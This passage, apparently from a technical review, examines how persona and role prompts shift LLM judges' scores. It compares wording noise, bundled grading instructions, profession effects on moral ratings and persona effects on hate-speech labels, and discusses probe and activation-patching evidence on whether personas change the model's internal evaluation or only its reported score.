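| Rate the coherence of a summary | 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
| Decide whether a statement is true | Yes or no | 5.7 points |
| Choose the better of two responses | A or B | 4.5 points |
| Choose the more relevant of two passages | A or B | 3.4 points |

Several of the judges come from the same companies and probably share quirks. After accounting for this, Bellibatlu and colleagues could be confident for only the top two tasks that the loss exceeded 2 points, the smallest they consider important in practice.

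Most of the extra instability on coherence comes from the longer scale. Reducing the ratings to high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3) cut the loss from 18.1 to 7.4 points, and most disagreements were between neighbouring scores. If an experimenter adds a role and a fifth of the ratings on a five-point scale change, the change may reflect only this instability.

They excluded any result where the judge agreed with itself less than 90% of the time, because an inconsistent judge has less agreement to lose. When they ran Haiku through an agent harness (software that lets a model work in several steps), its agreement with itself on coherence fell to 68.4%. The apparent drop in agreement from rewording also shrank, from 20.6 to 12.4 points, although the judge had become less reliable. An unreliable judge could seem unaffected by a role for the same reason.

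These figures are a baseline for claims about how many verdicts changed, not for claims about the average score. If rewording turns three verdicts in a hundred from yes to no and another three from no to yes, 6% of the verdicts have changed but the average hasn't. A role that lowers nearly every score is therefore harder to attribute to random effects of wording. Wording could still be the cause, though, since version 3 of Zhang's prompts raised the harm rate in all four combinations.

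Bellibatlu and colleagues had no independent check that the prompts in each pair call for the same judgment. They printed all the templates, and the wordings look equivalent, but a small difference in meaning would count as noise. They also included no OpenAI models among the judges.

### The same judge, asked again

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) is a smaller study of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. Each model compared two good answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's majority verdict on the same question. The answers were deliberately close in quality, so this was a hard test. The order of the two answers also varied at random between trials, and GPT-4o-mini tended to prefer whichever came first, so not all of the variation was chance.

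At temperature 0, the least random setting, the rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. An experimenter who runs a judge once with a role and once without would see some verdicts change even at that setting.

Yagubyan then compared two prompts on ten of the questions. One began "You are an impartial judge" and the other asked the model to "act as a fair and unbiased evaluator". The majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. The two prompts describe practically the same role, but if they had described different roles, it would have been easy to attribute the changes to the role.

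But the second prompt also contained step-by-step instructions, so the two prompts were not quite equivalent. Each majority came from only 20 trials, and on a close question it could change by chance. The result is more useful as a warning about small experiments than as an estimate of how much wording matters.

*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examines which features of a prompt predict how well different judge models agree with one another. The study sorted 50 judge prompts by six features, including how they establish the judge's identity or authority, and compared the results with random groupings. The role framing explained about 34% of the variation in agreement among paraphrases of the same prompt, but with only about five paraphrases to sort, random groupings explained similar amounts.

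None of the other five features, including length and choice of verb, did better than chance either. The finding counts against the idea that a well-chosen role makes judges more consistent with one another. It doesn't rule out an effect on strictness, since a role that made every judge equally harsh might leave the agreement between them unchanged.

### Instructions inside the role

The instructions that accompany strict and lenient roles are a more obvious explanation for the largest effects than wording noise, which is an unlikely one. The strict role prompt that Laddha and colleagues used has six sentences, and only the first, "You are a highly critical academic reviewer", assigns a role. The other five are grading instructions, the last of which is "If uncertain, lower the score."

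Some of these instructions also conflict with the task. The main prompt included an instruction to ignore the student's reasoning, but the strict role prompt included one to penalise missing steps. A judge that followed the role prompt could therefore fail a correct answer because its reasoning had gaps. This might explain some of the 12 points of accuracy that Phi-4-mini lost under this role when it reasoned at length, since reasoning gives a judge more opportunity to look for gaps.

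The lenient role prompt has a similar problem. It included an instruction to give partial credit, but the only verdicts available were correct and incorrect. The judge could therefore give credit for a half-right answer only by marking it correct.

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested changes to the instructions while keeping the role the same. The judges read a research report or the full record of a coding agent's work and decided whether it met one requirement. People had labelled every case. The coding prompt always began "You are an Agent instruction-following evaluator", and the researchers added a few lines at the end.

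The strict ending was an instruction to fail the work if the evidence was "implicit, ambiguous, partial, or missing a key detail". The flexible ending was an instruction to accept different wording or a different order if the meaning was the same. The table shows how each ending changed balanced accuracy on the coding tasks, compared with the prompt with neither. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of met requirements that the judge passes and the share of unmet requirements that it fails.

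| Judge | Strict ending | Flexible ending |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | +11.8 | −5.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +8.5 | −5.6 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | +2.8 | +1.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −1.0 | −8.1 |
| GLM-5.1 | −4.6 | −4.1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | −9.2 | −2.5 |

The largest of these changes are about as big as the largest role effects that Laddha and colleagues found, even though no role changed. Repeated runs of the same coding prompt typically varied by only 0.25 to 1.08 points, so randomness in the judges' output does not explain the changes well. The changes were smaller on the research reports, from −4.0 to +2.4 points.

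Peng and colleagues conclude that weaker models are more sensitive to the prompt. That fits Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B, the two weakest of the six models on coding, but not Kimi K2.6, the strongest, which lost 9.2 points with the strict ending.

The pass mark may explain the pattern better. GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.5-27B improved with the strict ending and got worse with the flexible one, as expected if they were too lenient to begin with. Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM got worse with both, perhaps because their pass marks were already about right. Seed 2.0 Pro improved with both, which a shift in the pass mark can't explain, but its gains were small.

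The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because this experiment used only a fifth of the items. If the coding subset had the same mix of labels as the full set, only about 29 of its roughly 169 items had an unmet requirement. The score averages four categories of requirement, so each category might contain about seven of these items. Changing the verdict on one of them would then move the overall score by nearly 2 points, so Qwen3.5-27B's gain of 11.8 could come from a handful of verdicts.

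### Telling role and instruction apart

A simple experiment would separate the two by testing the role and the instruction alone as well as together. Suppose a judge rates essays from 1 to 5 and gives these average scores:

| Invented example | No extra instruction | "If uncertain, lower the score" |
|---|---|---|
| No role | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| "You are an academic reviewer" | 3.7 | 3.2 |

The table shows that the reviewer role accounts for 0.1 points of the 0.6-point fall and the instruction for 0.5. Someone who tested only the complete role prompt against the baseline might attribute the whole fall to the role.

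The role and the instruction might also reinforce each other. If the score in the bottom right were 2.8, the combined fall would be 1.0, which is 0.4 more than the sum of the separate effects. That would suggest that the role makes the judge apply the instruction more severely, even though the role has little effect on its own.

Most of the harm from Habibullah and colleagues' "HARSH teaching assistant" prompt came from its two added sentences. Zhou and colleagues compared 29 social roles in prompts that differed only in the name of the role, and found similar results across them. Both findings suggest that the name of a role has less effect than the instructions that usually come with it, although Zhou and colleagues gave the roles to the model writing the answers, not to a judge.

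### Controls for a role experiment

The baseline should differ from the role prompt only in the role. Deleting the role line also shortens the prompt and changes its opening, so a better comparison would replace the line with a sentence of similar length that assigns no identity, such as "The following text contains an evaluation task." An irrelevant role is another useful control, because if "you are a gardener" changes the scores as much as "you are an expert referee", expertise isn't the cause.

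Each condition also needs several wordings, and most role experiments use too few. Testing one role sentence on 10,000 items gives a precise estimate for that sentence but little evidence about the role in general. The wordings should come in matched pairs that share every word except those that assign the role.

Zhang's results for DeepSeek V3 suggest roughly how much matching would help. The identity lowered the harm rate by about 2 points on average, while harm rates across the three versions of the same combination typically had a standard deviation of 7.4 points. With unrelated wordings, an experimenter would need about 200 wordings per condition for an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small. Differences between prompts with the same version number had a standard deviation of only 3.1 points, so about 20 matched pairs would be enough. These estimates rest on only six pairs, which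 Zhang did not deliberately match, but testing 20 pairs would be practical.

The experimenter should also run some of the prompts twice unchanged, as Bellibatlu and colleagues did, to see how often the judge gives different answers to the same prompt. Where the items have known answers, the experimenter should report the shares of good and bad items that pass, not just the accuracy. The experimenter should also publish the complete prompts, including the message that presents each item. Without those messages, nobody can tell why version 3 of Zhang's prompts produced such high rates.

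Finally, the result should hold for more than one judge. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) gave personas to models that answer questions and checked the scores with a judge from another model family. Two of the measured effects depended on the original judge. A persona can also make an answer longer, which a judge may reward, so the study compared answers of similar length. One effect was no longer significant after adjusting for length. Giving the role to the judge avoids the length problem because the answers stay fixed, but the experiment still needs a second judge model.

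## Which actions a role can re-score, and by how much

Killing is a grave act, one that most people condemn whatever their job or politics. Breaking the law is contestable, because its wrongness depends on the law and on who is judging. A role that only changes how bad an act must be before the evaluator rejects it should affect the scores of both acts, while a role that brings its own values should mainly affect the scores of acts on which people in that role have distinctive views. Few roles come with a distinctive view of killing.

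### Twenty professions and ten moral rules

Fourie and colleagues compared the two kinds of act in 12,000 conversations between scripted users of different professions and two models, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Neither model reasoned before answering. The acts came from the philosopher Bernard Gert's account of common morality, which holds that people everywhere share ten basic rules. Five forbid harming someone directly, by killing, causing pain, disabling, or taking away freedom or pleasure. The other five forbid deceiving, breaking promises, cheating, breaking the law and failing in one's duty.

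The user named a profession in the first of four opening messages, then reasoned as someone in that profession would at work, without mentioning any of the ten acts. The fifth message asked the model to rate how wrong one of the acts seemed, from 0 to 100. Each combination of model, profession and act ran 30 times.

The role described the user rather than the judge. There was no role-free baseline, so the results show only how the twenty professions differ from one another. They cannot show whether all of them made the models harsher by the same amount.

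Gemini gave killing an average score of 99.5, with a standard deviation of 0.45, so a typical profession moved that score by less than half a point. For breaking the law, the harshest and most permissive professions were 21.7 points apart in Gemini and 36.2 in GPT-4.1-mini. GPT-4.1-mini's widest range, 36.8 points, was for depriving someone of pleasure. Each range is the gap between the two most extreme of twenty averages, and most professions shifted the score by much less.

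The direction of the shifts often made sense. GPT-4.1-mini rated cheating most harshly when the user was a casino pit boss, who supervises gaming tables. Gemini rated it most harshly for the corporate executive, then the pit boss. Debt collectors and repossession agents tended to get harsher ratings of law-breaking, and community organisers got more lenient ones.

The effect of the profession "judge" was less predictable. When the user was a judge, GPT-4.1-mini rated breaking the law near the top of the scale and hardly varied between runs. Gemini's rating for the same combination was much lower and varied far more, although Gemini also refused to answer relatively often in this case. Since one familiar occupation can affect two models so differently, roles such as "referee" or "game master" may also work differently across evaluator models.

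### A large share of a small spread

Fourie and colleagues also report η² (eta squared), the share of the variation in an act's ratings that lies between professions:

η² = SS_between / (SS_between + SS_within)

For each rating, SS_between adds the squared distance between its profession's average and the overall average. SS_within adds the squared distance between each rating and its profession's average. By convention, an η² of 0.14 or more is large.

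| Act | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Killing | 0.106 | 0.368 |
| Causing pain | 0.346 | 0.196 |
| Disabling | 0.438 | 0.447 |
| Depriving of freedom | 0.168 | 0.214 |
| Depriving of pleasure | 0.337 | 0.536 |
| Deceiving | 0.613 | 0.727 |
| Breaking a promise | 0.457 | 0.426 |
| Cheating | 0.435 | 0.441 |
| Breaking the law | 0.312 | 0.623 |
| Failing in a duty | 0.371 | 0.337 |

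Nineteen of the twenty values are large by this convention, but η² doesn't measure the size of a shift in points. Suppose a model rates an act 99 three times when the user is a physician and 100 three times when the user is a teacher. The profession explains all the variation, so η² is 1, although the ratings differ by only one point. If the ratings are 40, 60 and 80 for the physician and 60, 80 and 100 for the teacher, the averages differ by 20 points but η² is only 0.27.

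This is why Gemini's η² for killing can be close to the threshold for a large effect even though the score barely changes. It also means that the evidence for a contrast between grave and contestable acts comes mostly from the ranges in points. By η² alone, the user's profession had a larger effect on Gemini's ratings of disabling someone than on its ratings of breaking the law.

The vagueness of the acts may also contribute to the contrast. "Breaking the law" could mean tax fraud or a peaceful sit-in, and the model may interpret it as theft when the user is a pit boss but as protest when the user is a community organiser. The scores would then differ even if the model's values stayed the same. The role might matter less when a judge scores a specific action, such as the theft of a particular lamp, because there is less to interpret.

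Killing is less vague, but context matters there too. Fourie and colleagues point out that one would expect different answers for soldiers in combat and for physicians with dying patients. Their twenty professions included physicians but no soldiers, so the experiment had few roles that might change the score for killing.

### Personas for judges of hateful content

Hate speech researchers have given the role to the judge itself. Their judges label posts as hateful or not, and these labels are often contestable. In some cases, they also ran the same judge without a persona.

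The first results suggested that political roles hardly matter. In *The Impact of Persona-based Political Perspectives on Hateful Content Detection*, Civelli, Bernardelle and Demartini (2025) had one vision model label hateful memes while playing each of 60 personas from the four corners of the political compass, which has an economic axis and a social one. Agreement beyond chance (Cohen's κ) averaged 0.863 between personas in the same corner and 0.851 between those in different corners. Overall performance was nearly identical with and without personas.

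A larger study from the same group, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025), in *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, covered six open models. Each model first answered a political questionnaire as 200,000 different personas, and the researchers kept 400 with extreme results. On 10,000 posts about various social groups, the personas changed the text models' accuracy by at most 1.3 percentage points from the baseline. The share of posts that Llama-3.1-70B flagged ranged from 31.5% for authoritarian-right personas to 36.7% for libertarian-left ones. (In the relationship dilemmas of Liu and colleagues, by contrast, libertarian-left personas were the more lenient ones, so "lenient" and "strict" don't describe these roles well.)

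The same roles mattered much more when the abuse was political. Agreement (κ) between personas in different corners fell from 0.83–0.84 on the general posts to 0.41–0.56 on 688 posts that attacked political groups. For two of the seven targets, the table gives the share of these posts each judge flagged.

| Judge | Attacks on left-wingers: left persona | Attacks on left-wingers: right persona | Attacks on right-wingers: left persona | Attacks on right-wingers: right persona |
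|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.5% | 42.0% | 56.6% | 42.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 48.4% | 35.1% | 44.1% | 50.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 61.2% | 41.4% | 63.1% | 75.9% |

With a left-wing persona, Llama-3.1-8B flagged more attacks on both political sides, as it would if the role had only lowered its threshold for flagging. In the two larger models, each persona flagged more of the attacks on its own side, which a uniform shift in threshold can't explain. Larger models may be better at working out what a role implies, but two model families are too few to establish a trend. The personas were deliberately extreme. Since the dataset labeled all of these posts as hateful, Civelli and colleagues could not measure false alarms on political content.

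### Personality types and group identities

Assigning a personality to a judge can change its judgments more than assigning it a political position. In *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) gave four small open models the sixteen personality types of the Myers–Briggs questionnaire, a popular test of limited scientific validity. Each prompt named and described one type. The models then classified about 20,600 tweets as hate speech or not. People had already labelled every tweet as hateful or merely offensive, so many were close calls.

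Qwen2.5-7B's answers under different personality types differed on between 8% and 63% of the tweets, depending on the pair of types. The largest difference was between ENFP and ESFP, which differ in only one of four letters. As ESFP, the model preferred "yes" for every tweet, so the 63% is the share it cleared as ENFP. This difference is best described as the result of a threshold for flagging at the end of its range, where the model no longer distinguishes between tweets.

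Yuan and colleagues also surveyed 293 people, who labelled 20 of these texts and gave their own personality type. People with "feeling" types tended to flag more, whereas models given "thinking" types had a stronger preference for "yes". The personas differed from one another much more than the people did. Yuan and colleagues did not test the models without a persona, so it is unclear which types moved the judge away from its default.

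Gajewska, Derbent and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness in NLP*, did include one. They gave Gemini 2.0 Flash 1,200 statements about six groups, such as Muslims and women, and compared a persona from the target group with one from a contrasting group, such as Catholics or men. These are the average error rates over the six groups:

| Persona | Hateful statements missed | Harmless statements flagged |
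|---|---|---|
| None | 49.7% | 6.7% |
| Member of the target group | 59.3% | 4.3% |
| Member of the contrasting group | 63.6% | 4.0% |

Gajewska and colleagues emphasise that the target group's persona did better than the outsider's. They also write that the baseline typically fell between the two, but in their table for these simple personas, the baseline had the best overall score and the fewest misses for all six groups.

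The figures can be used to calculate d′, which measures how well the judge separates hateful statements from others, and c, which is higher when the judge is less inclined to flag statements in general. If flagging a hateful statement counts as a hit, d′ averages 1.60 with no persona, 1.53 with a persona from the target group and 1.48 with an outsider persona. c rises from 0.79 with no persona to 1.01 and 1.10, so the personas mainly made the judge less likely to flag any statement, hateful or not. With about 200 statements per group, the small differences in d′ may be due to chance.

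Longer personas, which the system built from Wikipedia searches, beat the simple baseline for three of the groups, whichever side the persona was on. These personas supplied background knowledge as well as an identity, so the gain can't be attributed to the role alone. *Robust Persona-Aware Toxicity Detection with Prompt Optimization and Learned Ensembling* (2026) reports that performance still differed between personas under every method it tried.

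None of this rules out noise from prompt wording, which Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024) had earlier tried to measure in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*. They had seven models rate 626 tweets for offensiveness and racism, from 1 to 5, with no persona, with 162 personas, and with 30 paraphrases of "helpful assistant", which should all describe the same role. Ratings varied more across the personas than across the paraphrases, whose ratings mostly stayed near the no-persona baseline. GPT-3.5, however, rated the tweets as more racist with the paraphrases than with no persona. Some roles therefore change ratings more than rewording does, but the personas included comedians and dictators, so this may not hold for a plain "expert evaluator".

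### Emotions and points of view

Changing how an act is described can change its score even when no role is assigned. In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) added an emotion to short accounts of everyday conduct. For example, a person who buys a puppy from a breeder instead of adopting one does so "feeling joy" in one version and "feeling remorse" in another. Seven models rated how acceptable each version was on a scale from 1 to 7.

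Qwen-3-8B's ratings shifted the most. Positive emotions raised them by an average of 1.21 points and negative emotions lowered them by 1.15, a gap of 39% of the scale. GPT-4.1-mini's ratings of law-breaking differed by about as much between the two most extreme of twenty professions. The emotions probably had the stronger effect, because their gap is an average over thousands of situations, while the profession gap comes from a single pair picked for being the most extreme. GPT-5.1's ratings shifted much less, by +0.12 for positive emotions and −0.24 for negative ones.

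Saim and Jiang also tested sets of four nearly identical claims, two reasonable and two unreasonable. For example, it is reasonable to expect a boyfriend to pay for dinner on an anniversary, but unreasonable to expect it because one has cheated on him. Adding an emotion reversed the order in up to 20% of the sets, so that the unreasonable claims scored higher on average. The highest rate was for Llama-3.1-8B with negative emotions, while for GPT-5.1 the order reversed in only 3% to 4%.

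The rating prompt probably encouraged these shifts, because it included all three versions of a situation and an instruction to consider how much the emotions changed the acceptability. Four people who rated 100 of the situations showed no consistent pattern. Their average ratings were 3.82 for the originals, 4.02 with positive emotions and 4.07 with negative ones.

The narrator's point of view also affects verdicts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, rewrote 2,939 dilemmas from the Reddit forum that Liu and colleagues used. Trivial edits, such as a change in the weather, altered 7.5% of four models' verdicts, which is within the range of variation between repeated runs. Retelling the story in the third person or in a more neutral first person altered 24.3%.

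In a smaller test, just moving the instructions from the user's message to the system prompt changed 22.5% of the verdicts. Experimenters often put a role in the system prompt, and if they also move the instructions there, the effect of the move could be mistaken for an effect of the role.

### Does the top of the scale protect grave acts?

The score for killing may be stable across roles simply because the scale ends at 100. The limit prevents harsher scores and can also hide greater leniency. Suppose scores are percentages and a role lowers a judge's severity by 1 log-odds unit, the unit used in the Rasch model, for every act. An act that scored 70 would fall to 46, while one that scored 99.5 would fall only to 98.7.

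A uniform change in strictness would therefore produce roughly the pattern in Gemini, with more than 20 points of movement for law-breaking and less than one for killing. Fourie and colleagues accept that the ceiling is at least part of the reason that killing moved so little. (A floor can do the same, as with the verdicts on harassment in Zhang's test of twelve prompts.)

The contestable acts provide a better test because their scores had room to move both ways. When the user was a community organiser, GPT-4.1-mini rated breaking the law much more leniently than average, but its score for depriving someone of pleasure had one of the four largest upward shifts. A uniformly more lenient judge would have lowered both scores. The profession therefore changed either the model's priorities or which specific acts it took the descriptions to mean, and the ceiling is needed only to explain the scores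 for the grave acts.

The results for emotions also suggest that a score shifts more when it has more room to move on the scale. Positive emotions raised the scores of unreasonable claims more than those of reasonable ones, which were already higher. Negative emotions lowered the scores of reasonable claims more. Agreement alone doesn't seem to keep a score from shifting, since the shifts were about as large where people broadly agreed about an act as where they didn't. For Llama-3.1-8B, positive emotions added 1.18 points when there was agreement and 0.92 when there wasn't, although Qwen-3-8B showed the opposite pattern. But these acts came from everyday quarrels, and people can agree that something is only a minor wrong.

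Ambiguity still has an effect when models choose among verdicts instead of giving a number, as they did in the study by van Nuenen and Sachdeva. When the original verdict was that nobody was at fault, rewriting the story changed it 54.0% of the time, compared with 8.9% when the other person was at fault. Some of that gap arises because some verdicts are more common than others. The other person was at fault in 55.6% of the original verdicts, so a model that picked a new verdict at random, at the same rates, would often pick that one again.

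More convincingly, the models' own inconsistency predicted the changes. The estimated chance of a change was 15% to 25% for cases on which a model nearly always repeated its verdict, and 35% to 55% for cases on which its verdict often varied. A role probably also influences a judge more easily when the judge's verdicts on an act vary, though this study did not give the judge a role.

Researchers could test models whose scores aren't already near the maximum to learn whether scores stay the same because models hold a firm view or because the scores have little room to rise. With no persona, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 2.00 out of 5 for harm on the questionnaire used by Costa and colleagues, less than half the average for all the models. If personas didn't change its harm score either, a ceiling effect could not be the reason.

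Researchers could also test more extreme roles. Luz de Araujo and Roth found that few personas endorsed racist beliefs, with most scoring around 3 or less out of 5. But GPT-3.5 scored 4.61 as Benito Mussolini and 4.08 as Adolf Hitler. A model that keeps a view when assigned twenty ordinary professions may still change it when assigned a role that openly rejects that view.

A third option is to have the model choose between two grave acts, such as two killings, because a choice has no top score. The Moral Machine dilemmas come close to this, and the progressive persona reversed GPT-4o's preference about social status in them. A role can therefore change which of two deaths a model chooses to avoid, even if it would leave the score for killing at 99 or 100.

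## Whether the model's evaluation changes or only the score it reports

Suppose again that a judge scores the theft of the lamp 6 with no role and 2 as a game master. The role may have changed the model's evaluation, so that it treated the theft as a lesser wrong. Or it may have changed only the report, so that the model assessed the theft as before but gave the score a game master would give. Roles can affect people in both ways. A referee can come to see shirt-pulling as part of the game, and a lawyer can argue a client's case without believing it.

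An agent that trains on the score gets the same reward either way, but the difference matters in cases the judge's designers never tested. If the judge's evaluation has changed, it might also be lenient about a forged letter or a bribed guard. If only its report has changed, its score depends on what it predicts a game master would say, and it might go back to giving a 6 as soon as a question seemed to fall outside the game.

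The distinction between changing an evaluation and changing only the reported score is less clear for a model than for a lawyer. Even without a role prompt, a model answers as a helpful assistant, a character its developers trained it to play. The practical question is therefore whether the model retains the assistant's evaluation while playing another role.

### What each reading predicts

If a persona prompt changes the model's evaluation, any signal inside the model that tracks how bad an act is should change along with the score. If the prompt changes only the reported score, that signal should stay the same, and runs with and without the persona should differ only when the model turns its assessment into an answer.

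If the evaluation changes, the model's written reasoning should also give different reasons about the act itself, for example that the neighbour lost nothing real. If only the reported score changes, the model might instead mention what game masters usually allow. This is the weakest of the tests, because a model can give reasons that had nothing to do with its verdict.

If a role prompt changes the model's evaluation, the effect should spread to acts the prompt never mentions and to tasks other than scoring, such as giving advice. A change in the reported score alone should stay closer to questions where the role has an obvious answer. But a model that imitates a game master well enough would show the same spread even if its evaluation had not changed, so behaviour alone may not be enough to tell which has changed.

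### Reading preferences from activations

As a model reads a text, each of its layers represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a simple formula applied to that list. It multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

prediction = w · x + b

A linear probe computes a reading, w·x + b, where x is the list of the model's activations, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. Researchers choose the weights so that the reading predicts something they already know, such as whether a statement is true. For example, with two activations, weights of 2 and −1, and b equal to 0, activations of 3 and 1 would give a reading of 5. If the same text under a persona produced activations of 1 and 4, the reading would be −2. The probe is the same in both cases, so the change must come from the model's activations.

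Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, built a probe for what a model prefers to do. They offered Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B pairs of tasks and let each model choose which one to complete. They used these choices to calculate a preference score for each of 6,000 tasks, then trained the probe to predict the scores from the activations at the end of the user's message. Its predictions on new tasks correlated with the scores at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. The models had no persona when the probe was trained.

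The researchers then took 500 harmful requests, paired each with a harmless one on the same topic, and supplied an answer that complied with the request, as if the model had written it. At the end of that answer, the probe scored the harmful items 4.52 points lower than the harmless ones under Gemma's default assistant, but 1.15 points higher under an "evil" persona, a man named Damien Kross who enjoys cruelty.

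The reversal looks like a changed evaluation, but it appeared only in Gemma and only at the end of the answer. At the end of the user's message, Gemma's gap between harmful and harmless items shrank towards zero without reversing. In Qwen, the gap shrank at both positions.

A shrinking gap is much weaker evidence than a reversed one. As a control, Gilg and colleagues trained a second probe on a text encoder, a separate model that represents what a text says and does not play a persona. This probe's gap also shrank under the evil prompt, from −3.23 to −1.01. A persona called Aura, which claims to have an inner life but does not prefer harm, narrowed the gap in both models. So a long persona prompt can apparently reduce the gap between harmful and harmless items even when it gives the model no reason to prefer harm.

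The position matters because a judge usually reads about the act in the user's message, where the evil persona did not reverse the gap. Other personas could reverse a reading there. For example, when Gemma played a compulsive liar, the probe's separation of true from false statements at the end of the user's message went from 1.9 to −1.84 standard deviations.

The evil prompt also differs from a role such as referee because it lists what the character wants, including threats, sabotage and manipulation, so the model did not have to infer those wishes from a job title. The probe measures which tasks a model would rather do. This overlaps with moral evaluation but isn't the same, because a judge can disapprove of an act and still be willing to score it.

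### Does the assistant's evaluation survive underneath?

Results from Gemma count against the view that every persona leaves the assistant's preferences unchanged underneath. If that view were right, a probe trained on the assistant should keep predicting the assistant's preferences whatever role the model played. Gemma's preferences as the evil persona had a correlation of −0.146 with its default ones, yet the assistant's probe predicted the evil persona's preferences with a correlation of +0.243. This accounts for only about 6% of the variation in those preferences.

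The probes' predictions also largely reflected the preferences of the persona that supplied their training data. Across 30 pairings of personas other than the assistant, the predictions correlated at 0.67 with the preferences of the training persona and at only 0.43 with those of the persona the model was playing. Some of this effect may come from the probes' weights rather than from anything that persists in the model. Gilg and colleagues found no sign that the assistant persona had a special influence. After they accounted for the training persona and the active one, what remained resembled the mathematician persona slightly more than the assistant.

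Small changes to a prompt could shift the readings for specific tasks. The researchers gave the models a ten-sentence biography and changed one sentence, so that the character found talks on AI, for instance, either fascinating or dull. In 36 of 40 such comparisons on Gemma, the task that matched the changed sentence shifted the most out of 50 tasks. A role can therefore alter one preference and leave most of the others roughly in place, as a role with its own values would have to.

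### Moral probes and contested acts

In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) probed morality directly. They wrote 8,000 short first-person actions in matched pairs of one acceptable and one unacceptable action, such as truthfully telling a supervisor "I'm sick" and saying it falsely to avoid a shift. They trained three kinds of probe on these actions without a persona, then told Llama 3.1 8B to respond as a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican.

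With no persona, the probes were right about 99% of the time on ordinary actions held back from training, and their accuracy stayed high under both personas. But their readings on contested actions changed a great deal. For actions that the researchers expected conservatives to defend, on topics such as abortion and gun ownership, the median probability of "acceptable" ranged across probes from 3% to 21% under the liberal persona and from 67% to 97% under the conservative persona.

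This resembles the pattern in scores, where roles changed the scores of contestable acts more than those of grave ones. But accuracy only measures whether the probe classifies an action correctly. If a persona lowered the probe's probability that a lie is unacceptable from 99% to 60%, the probe would still count as correct, so its outputs for the ordinary actions may have changed more than the accuracy figures show.

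The probes read the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers. The model may already be preparing its answer at that point, so a shift there could also mean that only the reported score changed. Two findings make a last-minute change less likely. The gap between the personas appeared about 40% to 50% of the way through the network's layers. In a related measurement on single words, about half of the difference between the personas remained when the researchers averaged over the whole message instead of using only the last token.

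Other evidence suggests that the answer itself forms later. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, a 2026 comparison of 14 models, estimated that judgments in the Llama and Qwen models reached half their final strength 60% to 90% of the way through the network. Political personas may therefore start to act before the model's answer has formed, though the methods differ and the two measurements may not be comparable. The comparison found no consistent difference in timing between moral and purely descriptive judgments, so timing alone doesn't identify a signal as moral.

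### Opposite day

The best reason to distrust a moral probe is that a prompt can reverse its output. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained an "ethics" probe on yes-or-no questions for Gemma 3 27B, then told the model that it was opposite day and that it should answer everything backwards. After a few examples, the probe's classifications of ethical and unethical answers had reversed.

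An instruction to answer backwards presumably doesn't change how the model evaluates theft. The probe had probably learned something closer to "the answer this conversation calls for", which is normally the ethical answer. The output of such a probe would also shift when the model plays a game master, even if only the model's report had changed.

Lampinen and colleagues tried to fix this problem for factual questions by adding opposite-day examples to the probe's training data. The improved probe stayed fairly steady on general science questions during long conversations, but it still reversed on questions about the conversation's topic. For example, after a scripted exchange in which the model claimed to be conscious, the probe classified "yes" as the factual answer to questions such as whether the model has subjective experiences. In another script, two copies of a model argued for and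 against their own consciousness, and the probe's reading swung back and forth as the speaker changed.

They interpret this as role-play, not as a change in what the model believes. Science-fiction stories that the model appeared to have written on request shifted the readings much less, so the content of the text can't be the only cause. The swings suggest a third possibility for judges, which is that a role might change the model's internal assessment, but only while the model speaks in that role. They did not build an improved probe for ethics, so this evidence concerns only facts.

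### Swapping activations in a search judge

Probes show what a model's activations contain. Researchers can find out which activations affect the answer by copying them from one run into another, a method called activation patching. Wang and colleagues used it on models that judge search results, where the wording of the role prompt had changed the quality of the rankings.

They ran Llama-3.1-8B on the same query and document twice, once as a good search assistant ("capable", for instance) and once as a bad one ("unreliable"). They saved the activations from the good run, repeated the bad run, and replaced its activations at one layer and one part of the prompt with the saved ones. The outcome measure was the logit difference (LD), which is how strongly the model favours the expected answer, "Yes" or "No", over the other one:

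recovery = (LD after the swap − LD in the bad run) / (LD in the good run − LD in the bad run)

If the difference is 3 in the good run, −1 in the bad run and 1 after the swap, recovery is 2/4, or 50%. The swap has undone half the effect of the bad role.

In the early layers, only swaps at the role's words had much effect. In the middle layers, swaps at the task instructions began to have a moderate effect, and in the later layers the effect moved to the last token, where the model produces its answer. Swaps at the query or the document recovered almost nothing in any layer. Mistral and Qwen models of similar size showed the same broad pattern, with slightly more mixing when they compared two documents.

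The model seems to represent the document in much the same way as a "clumsy" assistant and as an "expert", even though the prompt placed the role before the document and so could have changed how the model read it. The difference seems to be in how it carries out the instruction. This is closer to a changed report than to a changed reading of the evidence, although the results would look similar if the model applied a different standard to the same reading.

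Patching can miss an effect that exists in several places. When the researchers swapped only the document's activations, the words of the bad role were still in the prompt, and later layers could draw on them. The roles were also about competence. A model needs to keep track of the right answer to rank passages "wrongly", but it does not need to preserve its default verdict on a theft to play a game master.

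### Written reasons and behaviour

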